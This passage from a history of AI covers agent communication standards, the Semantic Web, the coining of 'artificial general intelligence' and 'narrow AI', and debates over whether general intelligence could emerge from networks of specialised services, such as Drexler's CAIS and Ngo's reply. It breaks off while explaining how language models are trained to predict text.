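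FIPA's definition also rules out some ordinary messages. A hotel's booking program can't use "inform" to confirm a guest's arrival date, because it got the date from the guest's program and so believes that program already knows it. One proposed definition of KQML's "tell" allowed a program to tell another only what the other wanted to know, so a program couldn't volunteer a warning. Labrou and colleagues suggested adding a second kind of "tell" to allow this.

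They suspected that most programmers would ignore these definitions and rely on their own understanding of words like "inform". That may be more practical, but it defeats the purpose of a standard, since two programs could use the same message type differently and their developers could both claim to comply.

Researchers eventually turned against basing the rules on belief. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), nine specialists with quite different views agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems, in which different people build the programs. They also agreed that a message's meaning should depend on social facts such as commitments. For example, an offer from a merchant's program can commit the merchant to deliver the goods if the customer pays. Anyone with a record of the messages, the payment and the delivery can check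 whether the merchant kept the commitment, whatever the program believed.

Commitments seem a much better basis for dealings between strangers, who can't assume each other's sincerity. But messages can cross in transit, so the customer's record may show a commitment that the merchant's doesn't. Chopra had worked on rules to prevent such disagreements. Two of the other specialists, Jones and Artikis, doubted that commitments alone could express everything that programs need to communicate. The group conceded that their field had had a "somewhat muted" impact and had grown little.

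### Why open cooperation stayed rare

By the late 1990s there were many networks of communicating programs, but each was largely closed to outside programs. *KAoS*, a description of an agent framework developed at Boeing, observed in the mid-1990s that programs built in one framework could seldom communicate with programs built in another. Labrou and colleagues found that, after eight years of experiments, different versions of KQML still generally couldn't work together. As of spring 1998, they knew of no published, working system described as using FIPA's language.

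Part of the trouble was that the standards left out services that any open network needs. A new program had no public directory where it could register and find others, so every project built its own. Labrou and colleagues thought that researchers had spent so much time on this infrastructure that they had neglected to develop compelling applications. (The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which connect language models to tools and to one another, are recent attempts at common infrastructure.)

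Agreeing on meanings was a deeper difficulty. Munindar Singh, who had worked on the telecommunications prototype and was one of the nine specialists, came to think that researchers should stop trying to design one language for every purpose. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, argues that applications are too diverse for a fixed set of message types. The standard meanings are rarely adequate, so developers add undocumented meanings of their own. Two programs may then follow the same published standard and still misunderstand each other, because only each program's developers know everything its messages mean.

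Teams also had little incentive to make their systems work together. Labrou and colleagues thought this was the main reason KQML systems couldn't do so, since research groups gained nothing from it. The translator calculation doesn't account for this problem. Forty translators can serve 20 systems, but only after all 20 teams have written theirs. The first team to write its pair can't exchange knowledge with anyone, and the second can exchange it only with the first. Each team has to do its work immediately for a benefit that depends on what other teams do later. A company that had spent years building a knowledge base might also prefer not to share it with competitors.

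The Web spread during the same years without requiring anyone to agree on what "snow" or "transaction" meant. Its standards covered how to request and display a page, and a person read the page's contents. Labrou and colleagues noticed that the message languages had developed separately from the Web. No major company or internet standards body had shown much interest in them.

### The Semantic Web and narrower successes

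In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, and two colleagues proposed a Semantic Web, in which pages would include statements that programs could interpret. In their main example, a brother's and sister's software agents find a clinic for their mother and fit the appointments around both their diaries. This was close to the Knowledge Sharing Effort's aim, since the agents would need to use information from organisations that had never planned to work together.

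The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the Web, had already adopted RDF, a format that expresses information as three-part statements, such as "this clinic", "opens at" and "8 a.m." RDF uses web addresses as names for things and relations, so two publishers can use the same term by using the same address. In 2004 the consortium added OWL, a language for writing ontologies. OWL builds on the KL-One family of languages that the second working group had tried to standardise, and Peter Patel-Schneider, who had co-led that group, helped design it. Tom Gruber, one of Neches's colleagues, later wrote that the effort's layers had survived "somewhat scathed" in the Semantic Web.

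A shared address identifies a term but doesn't make people use it the same way. One clinic might use "opens at" for when it unlocks its doors and another for its first appointment. Adding the statements was also extra work for publishers, who had to do it before there were many programs to read them. KQML had faced much the same problem. By 2010, nothing like the family's agents was in general use.

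Shared vocabularies did better when they covered a limited field. In 1998 biologists who ran separate databases on fruit flies, mice and yeast started the Gene Ontology, a common set of terms for what genes and their products do. A researcher who finds an interesting gene in yeast can use these terms to look for genes with a similar role in mice. The people who maintain the databases have similar training and can discuss what a term should cover, and their own users benefit.

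Simple web markup also spread widely. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a vocabulary for labelling things such as recipes, events and products on websites. Search engines may display the cooking times that a recipe site labels, so the site's owner has a reason to add the labels even if no other recipe site does. Information passes mostly from the site to the search engine, with no negotiation and very little reasoning.

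R. V. Guha was one of schema.org's founders. In 1994, he and Lenat had argued that a shared vocabulary achieves little unless the programs also share the knowledge behind it. Markup for cooking times can work without most of that knowledge because the person reading the search result already has it.

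## How narrow AI and artificial general intelligence got their names, 1995–2022

By the mid-1990s most AI researchers had settled into working on limited problems. They knew that a program for diagnosing infections differed in kind from a machine that could think about any subject, but they had no agreed names for the two.

### Nilsson's performance programs

In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson called specialised AI programs "performance programs". He described how they had displaced the goal of AI's founders, a program that could solve problems as generally as a person can. He thought AI researchers were about to turn back towards that goal, with general programs that would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

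A florist works this way when she phones the weather office and then looks up a route. She can't forecast snow, but she knows when a forecast would help and what to do if nobody answers.

A year later, Nilsson made the idea more concrete on a panel that looked for problems researchers had a good chance of solving within five to ten years. *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996) collected the proposals. Nilsson asked for the software to run an errand robot in an ordinary office building with no special equipment for robots. The people who worked there would know what the robot could sense and carry, but not which jobs its programmers had in mind. The robot had to do any task they might reasonably expect of it, or learn the task from their instructions, and work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. It could make common-sense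 mistakes as long as it learned from them.

Nilsson doubted that programmers could anticipate every request, so he expected the robot to build some of its own routines. The general program therefore has to use tools and also cope when it has no tool for the job, which the florist's three programs failed to do at the blockade. Nobody met the challenge within the ten years.

### Who coined "artificial general intelligence"

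The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worried about machines that could assemble products molecule by molecule and also copy themselves. A country that had them might multiply its weapons within days, and its rivals would be tempted to strike first. Gubrud thought "advanced artificial general intelligence" would make this worse by running the whole process without people. He meant systems, conscious or not, that matched or exceeded the brain in complexity and speed, could reason with general knowledge, and could take over nearly any industrial or military job that needed human intelligence.

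Few AI researchers seem to have noticed this earlier use of "artificial general intelligence". The phrase came up again in about 2002, when Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book with his colleague Cassio Pennachin. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, their provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less.

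One alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used for roughly the same thing. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted people who had built something like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning in philosophy. The term "general intelligence" had a helpful association with the g factor, psychologists' term for what different mental tests have in common.

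Goertzel has not always credited Legg alone. In the AI Podcast interview *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he says that either Legg or Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, suggested the term, and that both may believe they invented it. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after the book, when Gubrud told him about it. Legg or Voss probably came up with the phrase independently. But Gubrud had written for a conference on nanotechnology, and Goertzel's circle included futurists who followed that subject, so someone may have half remembered the phrase.

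The dates don't agree either. Goertzel says the book came out in 2005, but its copyright page has 2007, the year in which IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also says the term was popularised. The preface mentions three years of work, so perhaps Goertzel was remembering when he and Pennachin finished the manuscript. He also says he met Gubrud at the second AGI conference "in 2010", but that conference took place in 2009.

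In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that the work they had collected "has not been given a name before". That was probably true of the work, a field of research that they wanted other people to join, although Gubrud had already used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for a technology he feared.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow AI" also acquired its usual meaning in these years, though people used it for different purposes. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) applied it to systems that perform a specific, useful function that once required human intelligence, at least as well as people do. This standard is high enough to exclude a poor chess program, though MYCIN would probably meet it for prescribing drugs. Kurzweil listed many narrow systems, in fields from medicine to finance, as evidence that AI was making progress.

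Goertzel and Pennachin used "narrow AI" for research aimed at programs for specific tasks, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars, without requiring the programs to meet any standard of performance. This included most of the AI research of the day, and they hoped to challenge its "overwhelming dominance". The term could therefore be a complaint in their book, although Kurzweil's had used it in a way that could count as praise.

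The complaint came from a small group. Legg and Pei Wang, another contributor, had both worked for Goertzel's company Webmind. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI researchers had retreated from the large questions after early hype and failed predictions. Some colleagues thought the retreat was a mistake. Many others took it as a sign that the field had matured, and considered thinking machines unrealistic even in the distant future. Announcing a project to build one in 2006 meant returning to a goal that had come to embarrass the rest of the field.

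The group held a workshop near Washington in 2006, started an annual conference in 2008, and launched a journal in 2009 with Wang as its editor. Members could now present their work to people who already accepted its aim. Goertzel later said that the term had served a "sociological function", since people with a technical background understood it immediately. The term also led to a new label for researchers outside the group. A specialist who had only ever claimed to work on speech recognition was now a narrow AI researcher, because of a distinction other people had drawn.

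In practice the boundary between narrow and general AI was less clear. Goertzel did narrow work himself, including machine learning on genetic data, and he disliked "Real AI" as a title partly because such work was real too. The book's chapter on Novamente, the general system he and Pennachin were designing, has an appendix on using the system to find patterns in biological data.

The embarrassment lasted for some time. A magazine article republished by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes Demis Hassabis giving a talk in San Francisco in August 2010. He began to say that he would discuss approaches to building something, stalled, and then said "AGI". That year he founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, and by 2018 OpenAI had built its charter around the same term. The companies had money, and soon had results that the conferences had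 lacked, so they could advertise jobs using an ambition that had previously counted against researchers.

### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is called the AI effect. Douglas Hofstadter popularised a short version, which he attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an odd paradox that other fields absorb AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved.

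Chess is the usual example. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played Deep Blue in early 1996 and wrote that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence" across the table. Selman and colleagues concluded that fast brute-force search can work much better than sophisticated search guided by heuristics, and admitted that many AI researchers might not like it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, complained on the same panel that chess programs played nothing like people. He wanted one that played as a person does, and suggested testing it on Go, where he thought tree search wouldn't work. These remarks came a year before Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov.

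The people who first proposed chess as a test believed that a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. Deep Blue proved them wrong, so it was sensible to stop using chess as evidence of general intelligence. In some other cases, changing the test after a machine passes it is unfair and amounts to moving the goalposts. The psychologist and computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo made a point related to the chess example in 2017. Mind Matters (2025), a website sceptical of claims about machine intelligence, summarises it as a paradox in which AI researchers have been very good at building systems that do tasks like chess without being intelligent.

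The label "narrow AI" let people keep counting these successes as AI. Under Tesler's rule, chess is no longer AI, but in the newer vocabulary a chess program is AI of a lesser kind. When DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used neural networks to guide a tree search, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, hardly anyone denied that it was AI, but people called it narrow. No single task can establish that a system has AGI, so solving another game can't discredit the term, but this also makes it hard to say in advance what would show that a system has it.

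### What narrow work could contribute

People who agreed on the two names still disagreed about whether progress in narrow AI brought general AI any closer. Wang thought it mostly didn't, because the two had different aims and methods. He argued that solutions to specific problems mix general principles with tricks that work only for those problems, and that the two are very difficult, if not impossible, to separate afterwards. He thought general AI had to start from different assumptions. It had to work with too little knowledge and time, accept tasks that nobody had planned for, and learn from its own experience. In his view, a system's intelligence depends on what it can learn to do rather than what it can already do.

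EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN without its medical rules, suggests that Wang overstated how hard it is to separate the reusable part of a system from the rest. But EMYCIN couldn't learn new rules by itself, which fits Wang's larger argument quite well, because the reusable part was not the part that adapts.

Kurzweil saw narrow AI mainly as a source of techniques. His toolkit included neural networks, statistical models and genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating natural selection. He expected brain research to add to the toolkit, and researchers to build strong AI by combining its techniques. Techniques do spread from one field to another. According to Brooks, all the competitive speech-recognition systems in 1996 used hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence, such as words, from a visible one, such as sounds. By then, biologists were using the same models to find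 genes in DNA.

*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a review of the field by Stanford's AI100 project, describes how the debate moved from general methods in the 1960s to expert systems in the 1980s and back to general methods in the 2010s. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a machine learning researcher, argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power work best in the end. Brooks replied that every notable success had also needed a lot of human ingenuity. If people have to supply fresh ingenuity for each new field, a toolkit of AI techniques can grow for decades without producing anything that adapts on its own. Kurzweil's view therefore depends on at least one technique taking over some of that work.

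Nilsson thought the finished specialised programs were themselves useful as components. Of these views, his is the closest to the old hope that expert systems would cooperate, but he wanted a general program to use them. Wang agreed, despite his doubts about narrow research. In Wang's design, a general core keeps a description of each tool, with the conditions it needs and the effects it should have. The core chooses a tool, runs it, monitors the process and checks the result. When no tool fits, the core works on the problem directly and accepts an answer that is good enough.

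Wang compared the core to a pair of hands. People can design a tool that does any particular job better than bare hands, but they can't replace hands by tying all the tools together. He thought that passing data between programs was technically easy but that doing it consistently was hard, because programs built by different methods usually rest on different assumptions, as the designers of KQML had also found. His argument challenges the emergence claim but not the composition claim. It doesn't prove that a bundle of tools could never develop a core, but it does mean that anyone who expects one should explain where it would come from.

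### Degrees of generality

Goertzel always considered generality a matter of degree. He wrote that no real system could be completely general, although some could be more general than others, and in 2010 he published a formal definition of generality that kept it separate from how intelligent a system is. Morris and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2023. In everyday use, though, people still classified systems as either narrow or general, and nearly every existing system counted as narrow.

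In 2019 Chollet divided that category into levels of generalisation, according to how much novelty a system can handle. His lowest level, below local generalisation, contains systems that don't generalise at all, such as a noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game and so never faces a position it hasn't covered. He thought machine learning had mostly been concerned with the local level since the 1950s. As a test of the broad level he suggested a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, which is similar to Nilsson's office errands. The top level covers the range of tasks that people can learn.

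Chollet also proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system gains skill across a range of tasks, given what its developers built in and how much experience it needed. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and learn the same fifty card games to the same standard, but one needs ten hands of each game and the other needs ten million. Both are narrow by the usual definition, and a list of what they can do wouldn't distinguish them, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

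IBM used "broad AI" in a more commercial sense. In talks from the late 2010s, Dario Gil, who became the head of its research division, placed broad AI between the narrow systems already in use and general AI, which he expected in 2050 or later. A broad system would handle several tasks, fields and kinds of data, and explain its results. Businesses had good reason to want this even if they had no interest in general AI, because they often have little data for any one task and can't afford to build a new system each time. But Gil defined broad AI by a list of desirable features and gave no way to measure whether a system had reached it.

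In 2022 Sepp Hochreiter, a computer scientist in Linz who co-invented a widely used type of neural network, called for a broad AI, drawing on Chollet's idea of acquiring skills. He wanted systems that transfer knowledge between tasks, adapt to changed conditions, reason abstractly and learn from few examples. He thought the most promising approach was to combine neural networks with the symbolic methods of earlier AI. His definition went further than IBM's, since a broad AI would use its senses, experience and learned skills to perform "any cognitive task", which makes it hard to tell apart from AGI.

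## Forecasts of general intelligence from networks, 1993–2019

Most of the researchers who argued over the names assumed that any general system would be designed as one. A few people instead expected general intelligence to come from a network, but they disagreed about what the network would contain and why it would become general.

### Vinge's waking networks

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), listed four ways it might happen. Computers might become "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists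 might also improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The network route is close to a pure emergence claim, because nobody designs the intelligence. Vinge said almost nothing about how it would emerge. He wrote that if networks spread into enough everyday devices, it might seem as if all our machines had suddenly woken. His best evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity if the people running them hadn't been able to consult its "group mind".

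An administrator with an obscure fault could find someone on Usenet who had fixed it before, which is a good example of composition. But people at both ends did the thinking. Vinge acknowledged this, describing the internet as containing millions of humanly intelligent agents, "ourselves". His example therefore has the same limitation as the comparison with corporations.

Vinge also suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. For some years a good team could beat a person or a program alone. This advantage lasts only while each member is better than the others at something, and the programs later improved so much that it became doubtful whether the person added anything.

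Vinge's deadline is still a few years off, and one of his other routes may still prove right. There is less support so far for the idea that a network's size alone can produce general intelligence. The internet connected about 1.3 million computers at the start of 1993 and now connects billions of devices, yet it shows no general intelligence beyond that of the people and programs using it. Someone could reply that it isn't big enough yet, or that its users wouldn't notice if it woke up. Vinge didn't say how big a network must be to wake up or how to test whether it had, so it's hard to say what would count against him.

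### Webmind and cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, who later chose "Artificial General Intelligence" as a book title, tried to build such a network. In the late 1990s he ran Webmind, a New York company that worked on a large population of software agents, some specialised for language, some for reasoning and some for finding patterns in data. He expected a mind to form from their interactions, and thought systems like this could eventually make the internet intelligent.

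Webmind's commercial products were more modest, and included software for classifying documents and predicting markets from the news. The company ran out of money in 2001, before the whole engine worked as a general system. The company's failure is weak evidence about the idea, because the complete design could not be tested.

Goertzel carried much of the thinking into his later designs, including OpenCog, an open-source project that began in 2008. These designs rely on what he calls cognitive synergy. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2018) proposes it as a principle that any system might need to reach advanced general intelligence with a feasible amount of computing. He argues that such a system has different mechanisms for creating different kinds of knowledge: facts, procedures, memories of experiences, what to pay attention to, and goals. Each mechanism gets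 stuck when it runs into its own combinatorial explosion, so the mechanisms have to be connected to help one another past those points.

Suppose a reasoning process is looking for a proof of ten steps, with ten options at each step. It has 10¹⁰ sequences to search. A memory process finds a similar problem from the past and proposes a result that should come halfway through the proof. If the proposal is right, the reasoning process has two searches of five steps each, or

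2 × 10⁵ = 200,000 sequences

This is 50,000 times fewer. But the reasoning process has to test each proposal, and each wrong one can use up another 200,000 sequences. If the memory process typically needs more than 50,000 guesses, the reasoning process would do better alone.

Goertzel expresses this kind of comparison in category theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with structures and the mappings between them. In a much simplified form, process B helps process A if

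T(A→B) + C(B) + T(B→A) < C(A)

C(A) is the cost of A finishing the job alone, and C(B) is the cost of B doing it. The two T terms are the costs of translating the problem into a form B can use and of translating the result back.

Most attempts to connect expert systems failed because they required too much of this translation. OpenCog's designers reduce it by having the processes share one memory, a network of labelled nodes and links that is similar to Hearsay-II's blackboard but more elaborate. Cognitive synergy is therefore a claim about combining parts that one team designed to fit together, and it gives little reason to expect the same from programs built by people who don't know each other.

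Goertzel hoped the formal version would help people prove theorems about general intelligence and assess how much synergy a design allows. It does not establish whether OpenCog's synergy is strong enough to matter, and OpenCog has not become generally capable. His claim that a general system needs separate mechanisms for separate kinds of memory also seems weaker now, because language models do a wide range of tasks with facts and procedures stored in the same numerical weights.

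### SingularityNET

In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET to try something closer to the old forecast, using programs that anyone could contribute. The project raised about $36 million in roughly a minute that December by selling digital tokens. Its founders planned a marketplace where developers would list AI programs and the programs could use the tokens to buy services from one another. A program that summarises web pages might find a paragraph in Russian, pay another program to translate it, and include the result in its summary. Goertzel hoped that general intelligence would emerge from enough exchanges like this.

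The design has a public directory, which the agent researchers of the 1990s lacked, and payment gives developers a reason to take part. Customers' ratings could help decide which of two rival programs to trust. The project offered less help with shared meaning, because a developer specifies what a program accepts and returns, but the buyer still has to know what the answer means. A market can also attract people to fill a gap, which a fixed network can't do, although it is then the people who adapt, not the network.

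The marketplace opened in early 2019 with a small catalogue of services such as image recognition and language processing. It showed that independent developers could list AI programs in one place and charge for them. It covers a range of tasks and offers some means of combining programs, but no general intelligence has emerged from it. A single language model can now do many of the jobs that the early catalogue divided among separate programs. Goertzel has continued to put much of his effort into a successor to OpenCog rather than relying on the market alone to produce AGI.

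### Hanson and Yudkowsky on trade between systems

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. They argued mostly about how suddenly AI would advance and whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. They also disagreed about whether capability would grow through many systems trading parts and content or inside one system.

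Hanson thought that an AI system's ability depended mostly on its content, the many modest pieces of knowledge and skill it contained. Because no single team could produce enough of these, he expected teams that could use other people's pieces to outgrow teams that worked alone, and developers to move towards designs and standards that made sharing easy. Economies had grown this way, with firms buying most of what they needed. He admired Cyc, and agreed with Lenat that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

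Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture. He thought that what one AI had learned would usually be in a form that only its own architecture could use, so two different systems couldn't simply swap knowledge. But a system that improved its own design could immediately apply each improvement to everything else it did, including the search for further improvements. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly small differences from chimpanzee brains made people vastly more capable at all kinds of tasks. Our ancestors didn't get those differences by trading brain modules with other species.

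Both men returned to the argument in 2017 because of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. After three days of training it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour because a simple architecture had made centuries of human knowledge about Go unnecessary. Hanson replied that success at one narrow task was weak evidence of how much content a broad system would need. Hanson seems right about the limits of the example, since Go has exact rules and a program can play it millions of times, neither of which is true of running a hospital.

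Language models are better evidence because they are broad, and they partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. They needed an enormous amount of content, much as Hanson expected, but developers supplied it by training one network on text from many sources rather than by assembling other teams' modules. The weights of one model are generally meaningless inside another with a different architecture or training, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Research groups instead published methods, shared software and data, and used the output of one model to train another. Several companies reached similar levels within months of each other, which fits Hanson's view of the industry better than Yudkowsky's. Single systems had the broad capability, but they didn't first achieve it by redesigning themselves.

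### What researchers expected in 2012–13

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers about the likely route to general intelligence, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. Of these, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 26 belonged to the Greek AI association, and 29 were among the field's hundred most-cited authors.

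For one question, people chose the approaches they thought might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They could choose as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
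| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |

None of the options matches the prediction exactly. An integrated cognitive architecture, such as Soar or OpenCog, combines specialised processes, but one team designs the whole. Swarm intelligence involves abilities that no single member has, but the members are usually simple and much alike, as in an ant colony. Respondents could not choose separately built specialists that exchange knowledge, so the survey does not measure how many researchers believed in them. The idea was apparently not considered prominent enough to list, which is weak evidence that it had gone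 out of fashion by 2012.

The sample leaned heavily towards people who already took AGI seriously, and this affected some answers. Whole brain emulation, copying a particular brain in software, got 46 per cent among those from the AGI conferences and no votes from the most-cited authors. Neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware, which together come closest to describing what happened next, each got less than 40 per cent.

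### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the most careful modern version of the network idea. His talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), given at a workshop in Puerto Rico, presented the argument as a series of short questions. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks. If AI can automate human tasks, it can automate these as well, including building new AI systems. Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) and said that "comprehensive" served the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

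In the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defines AI systems by the services they provide, and expects most services to be bounded, with a definite task and limited time and resources. His standard example is a translation system, which takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It might need a lot of knowledge of history and chemistry to translate well, but it would use that knowledge only for translating. Such services therefore have narrow tasks but can have very broad knowledge, whereas MYCIN was narrow in both.

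A complex service can combine simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others. Drexler extends this familiar composition claim by adding services that develop new services. They would interpret a person's request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test it, then monitor and upgrade the result.

Only a programmer could have added a program for the blockade to the florist's network, but in Drexler's scheme development services do that job. The network can then gain abilities for tasks nobody had planned for. Each program, including the route program, stays narrow, and only the system as a whole is general. This also answers Chollet's complaint that the engineer is the only intelligent part of such a system, because the system now does the engineer's work.

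Drexler also proposed a way to find the right service. Developers could represent every task and every service as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar ones have similar vectors. A common measure of similarity between a task q and a service s is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

In a simplified example, each vector has three numbers, for weather, roads and prices. The florist's forecasting program might have the vector (1, 0, 0), her route program (0, 1, 0) and her price program (0, 0, 1). The question "Will the pass be icy on Tuesday?" might have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its similarity to the three programs is 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the question goes to the forecasting program. Real vectors can have thousands of numbers, and a network learns them from examples.

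Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of the space of possible tasks. A task that falls in a gap goes to a development service, which has a larger tile but takes longer the first time because it has to train something new. If that fails, the task goes to an even broader and slower research service. He notes that an existing algorithm could find the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds, and that the online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. This is good evidence that the lookup can work at a large scale, but much weaker evidence that a vector can capture what a difficult task requires, since a shopper just ignores a poor recommendation. Drexler was more confident in the tiles as a way of thinking than as a design. The scheme also does little for the driver on the mountain, who needs an answer before anyone could collect data on blockades.

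Drexler expected people to plan the development services and keep directing what they built, so he didn't predict that generality would appear without a design. He thought services might interact in ways that produced unintended, agent-like behaviour, but he discussed this as a danger to study. His argument is about the form general AI would take. It can't be used to show that general AI is possible, because he assumed from the start that AI would become able to automate all human tasks.

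### Would one integrated agent do better?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, replied the same month in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepted that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that a bundle of services could compete with such an agent once one could be built.

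Ngo's main reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how to split that between one service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays. He objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and what passes between modules, though he had no objection to modules as such. Systems trained as a whole were already beating systems with hand-designed parts, because people don't know what the best internal structure is. Harpy had beaten Hearsay-II in 1976 partly because its builders merged the separate kinds of knowledge in advance.

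People also use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do. Ngo argued that if a thousand services all need to understand language and human motives, it would be more efficient to build one system that understands both and can learn new tasks quickly. And something has to choose and combine the services for an unfamiliar job. This overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which would make it much like the general agent that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

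Drexler answers most of this in his report. He argues that a general agent would have to do everything the services do, including coordinating them and developing new abilities, so calling it one agent hides the complexity without reducing it. The overseer can itself be a group of narrower services. He thinks specialisation is useful because bodies of knowledge are often fairly independent. A company gains little by merging the daily work of its organic chemists with that of its accountants, and the person who manages both needs only a small part of what either group knows. Separate parts are also easier to test, reuse and check against one another.

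Drexler was sceptical that anyone could train one system for everything. Networks in 2019 had trouble transferring what they learned even between similar video games, and he questioned whether training a single system both to drive and to make witty conversation would have any great advantage. He thought a self-driving car should instead draw on a separate component that understands people. Data from roads, for example, contains far fewer children chasing balls than data from playgrounds.

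The playground example supports Ngo at least as well as Drexler. It shows that knowledge from one setting is useful in another, and one way to exploit this is to train a single model on both. Drexler is more convincing about coordination, since most large human projects depend on specialists whose manager couldn't do their jobs. But he defined comprehensive services to include anything an AGI could do, so the definition can't settle which kind of system is cheaper or arrives sooner. Hanson, who joined the discussion that February, thought the answer depended on how "lumpy" progress would be, meaning whether it would come from a few large advances or many small ones.

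OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. More than four years later, the essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued that the report had neglected foundation models and left readers picturing developers training a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy.

Drexler conceded much of this in his review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023). He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He wrote that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a single general system would be harder to build, and he now thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised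 group of task-focused ones. Specialised services were multiplying as he had forecast, but many of them now came from general models that developers had adapted to particular jobs with extra training and instructions.

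## How one trained model came to do many tasks, 2018–2026

The general models that Drexler hadn't expected began as programs for predicting text. By learning to predict an enormous amount of writing, they acquired many of the skills people had used to write it.

### Learning tasks by predicting text

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens so far. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this total over the training text:

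−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that actually comes next. A token that the model gives a probability of 1 adds nothing to the total, and the lower the probability, the more the token adds. Suppose a half-trained model is predicting the last word of each of three sentences (the probabilities are made up).

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The French for "the pass is closed" is "le col est … | fermé | 0.5 | 0.69 |
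| The valley road is 320 km long and the pass road is 200 km, so the difference in km is … | 120 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| The highest mountain in the Alps is Mont … | Blanc | 0.9 | 0.11 |

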